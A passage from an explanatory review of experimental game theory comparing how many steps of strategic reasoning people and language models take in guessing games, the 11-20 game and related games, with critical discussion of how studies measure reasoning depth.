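Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, report that quantal response fits a range of such games very well once it allows for risk aversion. But that combination can't fully explain the 96 percent. Quantal response alone already predicts too small a share of Top, and adding risk aversion lowers the prediction further, because risk-averse players value a large prize less than in proportion to its size.

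Goeree and Holt found a similar effect in the traveler's dilemma. Two players each claim a whole number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who made it also takes an amount R from the other. Each player wants to undercut the other by 1, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whether R is large or small. Nearly 80 percent of subjects claimed 180 when R was 180, but about the same share claimed 300 when R was 5.

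Quantal response can account for this because mistakes reduce a player's earnings only slightly when R is small. If R is 5 and the other player claims 300, claiming 299 earns 304 and claiming 300 earns 300. Limited depth of reasoning can also account for it. A level-1 player who expects a random claim should choose 180 when R is 180 and about 290 when R is 5. The people who claimed 180 may therefore have needed only one step of reasoning.

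### Depth people cannot reach and depth they see no use for

A guess alone doesn't show whether a person was unable to think further or saw no point in it against these opponents.

The newspaper contests can distinguish these two cases because some entrants wrote down their reasoning. Nagel and colleagues examined 50 *Spektrum* readers who described the full chain of elimination down to 0. Only 21 of them chose 0 or 1. The other 29 chose a higher number, and the 50 choices averaged 6. Those 29 were right to go higher, but most didn't go far enough. The winning number was 14.7, close to the 14.8 that a reader would have named by stopping at exactly three steps.

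Information about other people was more useful than extra steps of reasoning. Another 21 *Spektrum* entrants said they had first tried the game on others. Half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14 percent of all entrants. One ran it online with 150 people, got a winning number of 14.81, submitted 14.2 and narrowly lost.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, designed a more controlled test. Each player has a lower limit, an upper limit and a target multiplier, and earns more the closer their guess is to their target times the other player's guess. For example, your limits might be 300 and 500 with a target of 0.7, while the other player's limits are 100 and 900 with a target of 1.3. The product of the targets is 0.91, so repeated best responses push the guesses down, and your equilibrium guess is 300. If the other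 player's target rises to 1.5, the product becomes 1.05, repeated best responses push the guesses up, and your equilibrium guess is 500.

This change has little effect on players who reason only one or two steps ahead. A level-1 player expects the other to guess 500, the middle of the other's range, and so guesses 0.7 × 500 = 350 in both games. A level-2 player expects the other to guess 1.3 × 400 = 520 in the first game and 1.5 × 400 = 600 in the second, and multiplies by 0.7 to guess 364 and 420.

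The researchers had 88 students each play 16 games of this kind, with different limits and targets and no feedback. Each game allowed hundreds of guesses, so a student who repeatedly chose the exact number for one type was very unlikely to be doing so by luck. Forty-three students matched a single type exactly in at least 7 of the 16 games. Of these, 20 were level 1, 12 were level 2, 3 were level 3 and 8 were equilibrium players.

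Costa-Gomes and Crawford trained other students to find the guesses of one type, then paid them to play against a computer that followed a known rule. A large majority could find the equilibrium guesses. The researchers conclude that untrained students missed equilibrium mostly because of their beliefs about other players. This is good evidence that most students are capable of finding equilibrium, but these students had learned three methods for doing so, and those who failed a test on the methods had to leave. Some untrained students may not have thought of any of these methods.

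A two-player version of Nagel's game gives clearer evidence that ability matters. Choosing 0 is a dominant action in this version, so doubts about the opponent's reasoning don't justify choosing another number. With tau at 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that about 78 percent of people will choose 0. Camerer and colleagues report that more people choose 0 with two players than with three, but far fewer than the model predicts, so some people evidently fail to take even one step of reasoning.

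In the 11–20 game, Arad and Rubinstein infer that their students stopped at three steps because they didn't expect others to go beyond two. Even the six students who noticed that the chain of undercutting eventually returns to 20 went no more than three steps. The researchers suggest that the students' beliefs about others may reflect a limit of the human mind. Most people can't follow a sentence that nests four thoughts, such as one about what Ann thinks Bob thinks Ann thinks Bob thinks she will do. But players don't need to hold that whole thought, because they can just remember the last number and subtract one.

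People may also choose how deeply to reason. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, cite a model by the economists Alaoui and Penta in which a player takes another step of reasoning if its expected benefit outweighs the mental effort. Higher stakes should therefore make people think further. Beliefs about the opponent also matter, since someone who has worked out five steps may still play at level 2 against a person they consider naive. Alaoui and Penta tested the model by varying both the payoffs and what subjects believed about their opponents, and found strong support for it. Someone who plays at a low level in one experiment may therefore be capable of deeper reasoning.

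### Time, ability and practice

Extra time seems to raise the share of people who choose the equilibrium, which is 0. Nagel and colleagues gave economics students in Barcelona a week to decide at home, and about 7 percent chose it, compared with none in the five-minute sessions in Bonn. The students at home could talk to one another, so the extra time to reason may not explain the whole difference. Training in game theory appears to have a larger effect. In groups of game theorists and game theory students, 20 to 40 percent chose 0.

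Response times are consistent with this. Gill and Rosokha report that two earlier studies, one by Gill and Prowse, found that higher-level players think for longer. This correlation doesn't show that making a level-1 player wait would turn them into a level-2 player.

Most of the evidence links cognitive ability to higher levels. Gill and Rosokha studied 394 students who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma 25 times and took a test of matrix puzzles. Higher scorers were more likely to be level 2 and less likely to be level 1. Gill and Rosokha list six earlier studies, including one by Gill and Prowse, with similar findings in single rounds of play. They also list one by Georganas, Healy and Weber that found mostly no relationship. Camerer and colleagues mention a modest correlation between working memory and the tendency to eliminate dominated actions. Ability may help with beliefs as well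 as calculation, since in Gill and Rosokha's data it modestly predicted how accurate a student's beliefs about others were by the last game.

Guesses fall quickly when players repeat the game with feedback, though not necessarily because they think more deeply. Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the choices after each one. Among the groups with a target of two-thirds, the average fell fastest in one where it went from 37.7 in the first round to 20.2, 10.0 and 3.2 in the next three. Players who always took two steps from the previous round's average would have produced 16.8, 9.0 and 4.4 in those three rounds, which is close to the actual averages. Two steps was the most common depth in every round. The share at three steps rose from 12 percent in the second round to 25 percent in the fourth, but Nagel saw no general trend toward deeper reasoning.

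She proposes a simpler rule, in which players who lost consider whether their last guess was too high or too low relative to the previous round's average, and correct for that in their next guess. On average, 73 percent of the changes fitted this rule.

People reach equilibrium much faster when it is also the best response to what they have just seen. In Nagel's sessions with a target of four-thirds of the average, 100 was the best choice from the second round on, and 68 percent chose it by the fourth. With a target of two-thirds, the best choice kept falling but never reached the equilibrium of 0, and only one player chose a number below 1.

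Practice can even lead people away from equilibrium. Goeree and Holt describe a repeated traveler's dilemma with claims from 80 to 200 and R = 5, in which the average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth, although the equilibrium was 80. They also note that the effect of Row's own prize in matching pennies persists with repeated play.

Gill and Rosokha find more level-2 players and fewer level-1 players in the last of their 25 games than in the first. This may not conflict with Nagel's result, because they measure the depth of reasoning behind a plan for a whole repeated game, while Nagel measures it round by round. Gill and Rosokha also cite several studies that found levels rising from round to round.

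### Whether a level belongs to the person

If a level were a lasting trait, a person's level in one game would predict their level in another. Costa-Gomes and Crawford found support for this within one family of games, where 43 students clearly kept to the same rule while the limits and targets changed. The other 45 showed no such clear pattern. Some may have changed rules between games or followed a rule the researchers did not consider.

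Small changes to a game can shift the whole distribution of choices. The most common choice was level 3 in Arad and Rubinstein's original game and level 1 in the cycle version. Different students played the two versions, so the results can't show that any one student changed levels. But the researchers randomly assigned the versions within classes from the same university, so it is unlikely that the cycle group had so many more shallow thinkers by chance. More plausibly, making 20 more attractive led students to expect more people to choose it, which makes 19 the best response.

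Researchers also dispute whether choices that look like level-k play come from level-k thinking. In Gill and Rosokha's experiment, students chose one of ten plans for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and reported which plans they expected others to choose. Someone who picks "always defect" may expect opponents to choose among the plans at random, a level-1 belief, or to always defect, a level-2 belief. Others may pick it out of confusion. Because the same choice can arise in all these ways, Gill and Rosokha counted a student as level 1 or level 2 only if the choice and the beliefs both fitted that level.

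A substantial share of students met this standard, but the share depends on how much error the researchers allow. They chose the tolerance that places the most students in exactly one of the two levels. This choice favors finding such players, although they report that the results hold at other tolerances.

Wang and colleagues studied students' reasoning directly by putting them in pairs and having each student send their partner a suggested choice with a message arguing for it. Since the message was the only way to influence the partner, students had a reason to explain themselves fully. Research assistants judged the lowest level of reasoning consistent with each message before they saw the suggested choice.

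In the guessing game, 35 students revealed what average they expected from unthinking players. These beliefs had a mean of 57.6 and a standard deviation of 21, so it is risky to infer how many steps a student reasoned from the number they chose. A student who expects an average of 36 and takes one step chooses 24, which looks like two steps from a starting belief of 50. But on average the beliefs roughly matched the numbers suggested by the 11 students classified as unthinking, so the standard model is a reasonable approximation here.

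The level-k model fails in a rearranged 11–20 game that Goeree and co-authors introduced in 2018. The numbers are in a row of boxes, ordered from 19 down to 11 and followed by 20. A player earns the bonus by picking the box immediately to the left of the other player's. Starting from 20, a level-1 player picks 11, a level-2 player picks 12, and only a level-9 player picks 19. Yet people mostly choose 19 and 20, so the model would classify many of them as thinking nine steps ahead.

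The messages suggest a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues classified 31 of their 72 students as unthinking in this game. Twelve of them suggested 20, eight suggested 19, and the rest suggested various other numbers. Some of the apparent level-9 players had therefore not reasoned about their opponent at all. The more strategic students also misjudged what the unthinking ones would do. Goeree and co-authors instead proposed that players make errors at every level and expect others to make them too. The two accounts are compatible, and under both, a choice of 19 is very weak evidence of how far ahead a person has thought.

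## How many steps ahead language models reason

When a prompt states how deeply the opponent thinks, several current language models can work through up to ten successive best responses. It is much less clear how many steps they take without that information, or whether more inference-time reasoning increases the number. Most studies compare different models, and the few that vary the amount of reasoning within a single model use old or small models.

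### Early estimates

In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play a game in which five players each pick a number from 1 to 100 and try to come closest to 0.8 times the average. When the model answered directly, its average first-round number was about 47, which corresponds to 0.25 steps of reasoning from a starting point of 50. When the prompt asked it to think step by step, the average was about 38, or 1.25 steps. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so written reasoning added about one step. The content of that reasoning also mattered, since a prompt that told GPT-4 to predict the other players' numbers before choosing produced only 0.57 steps.

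In the researchers' own method, a program outside the model handles the recursion. It opens separate sessions in which GPT-4 simulates each opponent, and at the deeper setting, labeled K = 3, it opens further sessions to simulate what those opponents expect. GPT-4 then responds to the predictions. The K = 3 setting builds in two best responses, and GPT-4's measured depth was 1.89. The model could therefore carry out two steps when a program arranged them, but this is little evidence of how many it would take on its own.

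Going from K = 2 to K = 3 helped only against opponents that also reasoned fairly deeply. Against four opponents that answered directly, the K = 2 version won 82 percent of rounds and the K = 3 version won 77 percent. Against opponents using the K = 2 version, the K = 3 version won 60 percent and another K = 2 player won 52 percent.

In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Kader and Lee (2024) compared three standard models with three early reasoning models. They collected 100 sets of responses from each model in each game and estimated tau, the average number of reasoning steps in a cognitive hierarchy. They also fitted the hierarchy to data from earlier experiments with people.

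| | Guessing game, 11 players | Two-person guessing games | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | – | 0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 1.94 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Later work overgeneralizes when it cites this study as evidence that reasoning models think nearly three steps ahead, against fewer than two for people. Only o1-preview did so, and only in the two-person games of Costa-Gomes and Crawford. The other two reasoning models were close to the human figure in those games, and people scored higher than every model in the 11–20 game.

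The estimates are uncertain. The zero for people in the first column comes from Nagel's students, even though most of them did not choose at random. In the 11–20 game, Kader and Lee assume that each player undercuts the average request of the shallower players, which is not always the best response to a mix of requests. In their separate level-k estimate for that game, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scores at least as high as people.

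Changing the target to four-thirds of the average, so that each step of reasoning raises the guess instead of lowering it, reduced tau to zero for every model except o1-preview, whose tau fell to 0.95. A general ability to iterate best responses should have carried over to this version. Kader and Lee suspect that the models' training data mostly contained versions of the game in which guesses fall with each step.

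The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning models differ from the standard ones in other ways. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash have no score in the two-person games because they got nearly every preliminary question about best responses wrong. At least part of the gap between generations was therefore in the ability to calculate a best response, which a model needs before its depth of reasoning can be measured.

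### When two depths lead to the same action

All these estimates infer a player's depth of reasoning from its choice, which fails if two depths lead to the same choice. CHBench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, is vulnerable to this. They had six non-reasoning models play 15 games for 30 rounds each, with two or three actions per player, and estimated average levels between 0.66 and 1.13 with their level-k model. In a game with two actions, at least two of levels 1, 2 and 3 must choose the same action, and a model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma out of concern for the other player looks like one that chose at random.

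Liu and colleagues also let the models discuss each game with an advisor, another copy of the same model, before choosing. These discussions lowered the estimated level for five of the six models, so producing more text before a decision evidently doesn't guarantee a higher estimate. Showing the models the results of past rounds raised the estimate for all six.

Zhang and Sarkar avoid the ambiguity between levels by using games in which levels 0 to K all choose different actions. K is limited in any game with finitely many actions, because the sequence of best responses must eventually repeat one. A sequence with ten different actions can therefore identify levels 0 to 9 at most.

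The five-player game Ring 11–20 has a sequence of reasoning levels. Each player requests a number from 1 to 20, and earns a bonus of 10 for requesting exactly 3 less than the left neighbor or 3 for requesting exactly 7 more than the right neighbor. A player at any level above 0 compares the two requests that could earn a bonus with simply requesting 20.

| Level | Both neighbors request | Payoff from 3 less | Payoff from 7 more | Best request |
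|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 27 | not possible | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 24 | not possible | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 21 | not possible | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 25 | not possible | 15 |
| 6 | 15 | 22 | not possible | 12 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 | 19 |
| 8 | 19 | 26 | not possible | 16 |
| 9 | 16 | 23 | not possible | 13 |
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 | 20 |

At level 4, requesting 3 less would earn 18, less than a plain request for 20 would. The smaller bonus makes 18 the best request. Because a request of 20 could come from level 0 or level 10, Zhang and Sarkar exclude level 10 of this game from their accuracy figures.

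The study's other three games are easier to shortcut:

- In a modified 11–20 game, players request 50 to 70, with a bonus of 24 for undercutting by exactly 2 and 8 for undercutting by 1. The sequence is 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.
- In an all-pay auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12. A tie pays each player 6 before subtracting the bid. The sequence is 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10.
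- In a Nash demand game, each player demands 1 to 20. Both get their demands if the total is at most 20. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80 percent of its value and the higher one nothing. The sequence falls from 20 to 11 in steps of 1, and then jumps to 9.

In these games, a model that works out the first step can continue the pattern without reasoning about anyone's beliefs, except at the last step of the demand game. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) makes the related point that earlier work examines whether language models show strategic reasoning but doesn't isolate the mechanism behind it. Ring 11–20 partly separates continuing a pattern from reasoning about beliefs, because its pattern breaks at level 4.

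### Reasoning to a stated depth

Zhang and Sarkar tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9. The correct action is always one level above the opponent, so the target depths run from 1 to 10. Each model played each combination of game and depth 20 times.

In one condition, the prompt stated the opponent's level. It described opponents at levels 0 to 3 in words, for example as a basic strategic thinker who assumes that the other player naively maximizes its base payoff. For level 4 and above, it gave the level's number and the rule that each level best-responds to the one below. In the other condition, the models could only look up 30 of the opponent's past moves.

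The table gives the percentage of exactly correct actions, first with the level stated and then with past moves only. The second figure is for opponents with lambda = 10, the most precise of the three settings.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20, modified | 49 / 81 | 91 / 90.5 | 88.5 / 90 | 89.5 / 80.5 |
| All-pay auction | 54 / 14 | 92.5 / 10 | 87.5 / 14 | 91 / 18 |
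| Nash demand | 49 / 2 | 83.5 / 1 | 88 / 2.5 | 86.5 / 0.5 |
| Ring 11–20 | 41.1 / 61.1 | 86 / 64.4 | 71.1 / 65.6 | 86.7 / 55 |

Three of the four models were right more than 70 percent of the time in every game when the level was stated. Their results in Ring 11–20 are the most convincing, because a model that always subtracted 3 would have scored only 33 percent there.

Sonnet did much worse on this measure, but it rarely missed by much. When actions one level above or below the target also count as correct, its results with the level stated rise to 99 percent in the modified 11–20 game, 100 in the auction, 91 in the demand game and 97.8 in the ring. Random choices can also score points under this looser standard, with a random bid in the auction reaching about 26 percent, but Sonnet's figures are far above that.

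From target depth 5 onward, Sonnet tended to play one level too low, choosing the opponent's own action instead of the reply to it. To find out why, Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, copy out the chain of numbers in each written argument without seeing the target or the final choice. They checked whether each number was a best response to the one before and whether the chain was the right length. Sonnet's steps were correct, but it took too few of them.

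Sonnet stayed one level behind the target through depth 10, which doesn't look like a limit on how deeply it can reason. A model with such a limit would stop at some level and fall further behind as the target increased. Sonnet may instead have miscounted where the numbered levels start, since its errors began where the prompts switched from describing the opponent to numbering its level. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of wording from that of depth. Gemma's errors look more like a limit on depth, since it mostly kept up until depths 9 and 10.

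In this condition, when a model's written reasoning included a prediction of the opponent's action, the model's own action nearly always matched the depth of that prediction. The comparison probably overstates this agreement somewhat, because it excludes trials in which the prediction or the action didn't match a single level, and those trials are more likely to contain confused reasoning.

### Inferring the level from past moves

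When the models had only past moves, their accuracy fell below 20 percent in the auction and below 3 percent in the demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that having to infer an opponent's depth from its play sharply reduces accuracy. Their scoring may explain much of the drop, because it counts the reply to the opponent's most likely move as correct, while a textbook optimizer would reply to the whole mix of moves in the history.

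In the demand game, the scored answer can differ widely from the one that maximizes average payoff. A level-3 opponent demands 17 more often than any other number, so the scored answer is 16. But under the study's quantal response rule with lambda = 10, the opponent demands 17 only 44 percent of the time and usually demands less otherwise. Against that mix, demanding 16 earns about 5.7 on average, while demanding 13 earns about 9.4, so the study would mark a model that maximized its payoff wrong by three levels.

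The auction shows a smaller version of the same problem. For target depths 2 to 9, the bid that earns the most against the opponent's mix of bids is exactly one above the answer scored as correct. This fits the results well, since 10 to 18 percent of the models' bids matched that answer exactly, but 77.5 to 89.5 percent were within one level of it. In the demand game, where the best reply can be several levels away, accepting answers within one level barely raised the scores, and no model exceeded 6 percent.

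In the modified 11–20 game, the two kinds of reply are usually the same, and accuracy was high. The main exception is at target depth 10, where the answer scored as correct was 50 but the models requested 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 action. However, a level-9 opponent requests 52 only about 76 percent of the time, so undercutting it with 50 earns about 68.3 on average, less than the guaranteed 70 from requesting 70.

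These calculations make the low scores poor evidence that the models can't recognize an opponent's depth of reasoning, because a player can do well by responding to how often each move appears in the history, without working out the opponent's level. The calculations don't prove that the models were computing expected payoffs, although Zhang and Sarkar note that the models frequently described a distribution of opponent moves instead of a single one.

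The study also reports that models were more accurate when they wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's own choice. Across all three noise settings combined, Sonnet's accuracy was 40.3 percent with such a statement and 19.3 percent without, and DeepSeek's was 21.4 percent with and 10.4 percent without. This is only a correlation, since histories that clearly pointed to one level may have prompted both the statement and the right answer. Sonnet also made such statements in just 6 percent of trials.

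### The depth a model chooses for itself

A model that can reason to depth 10 on request may still name 33 in an ordinary guessing game, because it predicts shallow opponents or because the prompt doesn't lead it to reason further. Zhang and Sarkar's experiment can't show which depth a model would pick, since the prompt or the opponent's history always determines the target. They also didn't vary reasoning, as every prompt asked for step-by-step thinking. They requested the default reasoning effort for Gemma and Qwen but didn't specify it for Sonnet and DeepSeek, so Sonnet's lower scores could also reflect differences in how much the models reasoned.

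In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters play the two-thirds guessing game once, without telling them anything about their opponents' depth of reasoning. Each model's guesses concentrated on one or two numbers instead of spreading out as people's do. Guesses mostly fell as model size increased, but the largest model chose 44.4 almost every time. Even such a consistent choice leaves the model's depth uncertain, because 44.4 is less than one step counted from 50 but exactly two rounds of elimination counted from 100.

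These numbers can be misleading. The 3-billion-parameter model's average guess was about 0.9 when Teo compressed its weights to four bits, 44.5 at eight bits and 39.2 at sixteen. Teo treats the 0.9 as an artifact of the compression, though a guess that low would normally suggest nearly ten steps of reasoning. Making a small model's weights less precise is unlikely to make it reason much further ahead.

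Newer models may guess lower numbers. Teo cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which frontier models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for people. Teo varied model size but not reasoning, so his results don't show whether more reasoning would produce lower guesses.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes, on theoretical grounds, that people stop after a step or two because of limits such as working memory, even when they have plenty of time, while a reasoning model's depth depends on its compute budget, context length and training. It predicts that a reasoning model's departures from equilibrium will change with the compute budget but not with how the prompt describes the opponent. Zhang and Sarkar's results count against the second prediction, at least for explicit descriptions, because the models' depth rose almost one for one with the opponent's stated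 level. Testing the first prediction requires an experiment that changes the budget while keeping the model and game the same.

Very few studies from 2026 do anything like this with guessing or 11–20 games. The closest is a short paper by Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Four copies of the same Qwen 2.5 model played five rounds of a game in which they guessed numbers from 0 to 200, with half the average as the target. They played with and without a prompt to think step by step, and the researchers repeated this ten times for each of four model sizes.

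Step-by-step prompting made guesses fall faster in the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, while the models with 1.5 and 3 billion stayed in a narrow range with either prompt. Reasoning thus seems to help only models that can already use it. This fits the paper's finding that, in a mixed group, the smallest model often predicted the average and then chose a number above its prediction, although the target was half the average. Such a model needs to get one best response right before extra steps could help.

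The faster fall in the larger models' guesses is weak evidence that they reason more steps ahead. Nagel's students also lowered their guesses from round to round, and most of them could have done so by correcting their last guess without thinking further ahead. First-round choices would be more informative. The clearest comparison of first-round choices within a single model is still the 2024 one with GPT-4, in which step-by-step prompting added one step of reasoning.

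*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares thinking and non-thinking versions of models in games that include one called the 11–20 money request. Unlike in the standard game of that name, the lower request wins and the higher one gets nothing, so a player who expects the opponent to choose at random should request 11 after a single step of reasoning. A lower request therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has thought further ahead.

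## Best replies to real opponents, and exploiting weaker ones

Reasoning further than the other players can lower a player's payoff. When Nagel's students played the guessing game, the winning number was about 24.5, so a player who chose the equilibrium number, 0, would have lost to anyone who chose 22.2 after two steps of reasoning. The best reply depends on how far the others think, so an agent has to judge its opponents accurately as well as calculate.

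### Guesses against different groups of people

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on guessing games that earlier researchers ran with people. The prompt described the other players, and each model answered 50 times per game. The table shows the models' average guesses in three games with 18 players and a target of two-thirds of the average. The winning number is two-thirds of people's average guess in the original experiment.

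| Other players | People's average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

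Against Nagel's students, the five models guessed 15.6 on average, a little below the figure of about 18 that Teo cites. The models' average was 9 below the winning number, while the students' average was 12 above it. The two GPT models came closest to the winning number, with guesses near the two-step answer. Llama 4 Maverick guessed closest to the equilibrium and missed the winning number by more than the average student did.

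Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than people do. The guesses mostly fit this, since all five models guessed below people's average in the first two games and three of them did in the third. But people guess too high to win, so guessing lower than they do isn't necessarily a mistake. On average, the models guessed well below the winning number only against Nagel's students. They averaged 21.9 against first-year students, which is slightly too high, and 13.1 against game theorists, which is almost exactly right, but only because the GPT models guessed too high and Gemini and Llama guessed too low. So the models adjust to the opponent described, but most of them adjust by the wrong amount.

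The prompt makes it hard to tell whether the models were adjusting to their opponents or to a change in their own role. It described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as the other players, so a new description of the opponents also changed the model's own role. In a game with 24 players, Gemini's choices averaged 24.9 when the other players were described as people with low scores on a test of reflective thinking, and 0.4 when they were described as people with high scores. Gemini may have chosen lower numbers because it predicted cleverer opponents or because it was imitating a cleverer person.

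Rephrasing the prompt with synonyms shifted the models' averages by about as much as a full step of reasoning would. Against Nagel's students, GPT-4o mini's average rose from 22.2 to 33.5 and Gemini's fell from 14.9 to 7.5.

In the two-player version, 0 is the dominant action, so the description of the opponent should make no difference. But Llama 4 Maverick's guesses averaged 18.7 against a student and 0.9 against someone from an academic conference. Its low guesses were therefore probably a response to the opponent's apparent sophistication rather than the result of reasoning that 0 cannot lose.

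Adjusting to opponents may also require a fairly capable model. Among other Llama models, those with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters guessed higher against game theorists than against first-year students, and the 70-billion-parameter model barely changed its guess. The 405-billion-parameter model lowered its guess from 29.4 against the students to 11.6 against the game theorists.

People adjust to models too. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people who could find the dominant action in the two-player game were more likely than others to change their play against language models. A model that has learned how Nagel's students behave could therefore misjudge people who know they are playing against a model.

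### Replying to a belief

In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) separate what a model believes about its opponent from how well it replies to that belief. They tested eight models on the guessing game, the 11–20 game and a game the models were unlikely to have memorized, with six unlabeled actions per player and no background story. When the prompt stated the opponent's reasoning level, most models found the best response even at fairly deep levels, and the reasoning models did so more reliably. Many errors in the guessing game were arithmetic mistakes.

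The researchers then let the models decide how deeply to reason and changed only the opponent. The table gives each model's most common level in the guessing game. "Equilibrium" means the model went straight to the equilibrium answer.

| | No description | Human | Language model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2 | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| OpenAI o3-mini | Equilibrium | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
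| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3 | 2 | 4 | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Equilibrium |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Equilibrium | 4 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Equilibrium | 2 | Equilibrium | 5 |

Against a human, five of the eight models most often stopped after two steps of reasoning. Stopping there is close to the best reply to Nagel's students when the target is two-thirds of the average. Against a copy of itself, every model played the equilibrium. Responses from some models included the argument that a language model learns from human text and so probably reasons one level above people.

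The two pairs in the table suggest that reasoning can move a model away from equilibrium. Against a human, Claude 3.7 Sonnet most often chose level 2 with thinking on and level 3 with it off. DeepSeek-R1 chose level 2 and DeepSeek-V3 level 4, but those two models also differ in training. The Claude comparison avoids that problem, but the difference is small. Claude's final answer first appeared after 2.5 steps on average with thinking and 2.8 without.

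The models could reason further than their final answers reflected. In a separate set of runs, Claude with thinking worked past its eventual answer and then returned to it 37 percent of the time, and o3 did so 21 percent of the time. Similarly, some *Spektrum* readers described the whole chain of reasoning down to 0 and then named a higher number.

### Learning from what others did

An agent that knows nothing about its opponents can learn about them from earlier rounds. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* asks whether models do this by reasoning about the other players or by continuing a pattern in the numbers. In its main experiment, 50 agents running on GPT-5 each decide whether to join a shared project. Joining pays

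private value + β × number of participants − price,

and staying out pays 0. In equilibrium, an agent joins if its private value is above a cutoff that depends on the current price but not on past prices. The researchers presented the same six prices in different orders and measured the gap between actual and equilibrium participation.

With β = 0.25 and steadily rising prices, showing the agents three past rounds cut the typical gap from 6.2 participants to 0.8. With prices that jumped up and down, it cut the gap only from 15.9 to 7.3. At β = 0.75, where the others' choices matter more, it cut the gap for the jumping prices from 18.7 to 14.2. The paper concludes that the agents were mostly extrapolating trends, because the benefit of history largely vanished when prices had no trend.

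The full results are less clear. History more than halved the gap in the jumping sequence at β = 0.25. In another sequence without a steady trend, it cut the gap from 17.2 to 3.3, so the agents evidently learned something even when they couldn't extrapolate linearly.

Equilibrium is also a questionable standard here, because it is the best choice only if the other 49 agents follow it. When they don't, past participation is useful information. At β = 0.75, an agent that expects ten fewer participants needs a private value 7.5 higher to make joining worthwhile. Responding to history could therefore be good strategic reasoning about agents that aren't playing the equilibrium.

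Scripted opponents avoid this difficulty, because researchers can calculate the exact best response to them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) placed one model with five scripted partners in a game about a shared risk. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

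Suppose the partners always contribute 2, for a total of 100. The model can supply the missing 20 and keep 20 for certain, or contribute nothing and keep 40 with probability 1 − p. Contributing is better on average when p is above one half. If the partners always contribute 0, the group cannot reach the target, and if they always contribute 4, the group reaches it without the model. In both cases the best response is to contribute nothing.

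The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response happened to be an equal share of the target, which most of the models contributed by default. Some early contributions are reasonable, because the models didn't know that their partners were following a script. Contributions made after the outcome is settled are harder to defend, since they help nobody. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna made almost none of these, but Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 wasted between 8 and 16 units per game on them when their partners always gave 0 or always gave 4. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 both ran in versions without reasoning. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because the five models come from five developers and differ in many other ways.

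The models reacted to their partners, but not as a payoff maximizer would. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in contributions, and the level of risk explained at most 5 percent. For an exact best responder, risk would explain half of the variation. When the researchers asked them separately, three models could mostly identify the plan with the higher payoff at each level of risk, but they contributed nearly the same amount whether the risk was low or high. The prompt had no instruction to maximize one's own payoff, so part of the difference from a best responder may reflect a different goal.

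One of Qwen3-235B's mistakes hurt both the model and the group. With partners who always contributed 2, it usually matched them for nine rounds and then contributed nothing in the last, so the group missed the target by 2 units. At p = 0.9, keeping those 2 units lowers its expected payoff from 20 to 2.2.

### What a deeper player gains from a shallower one

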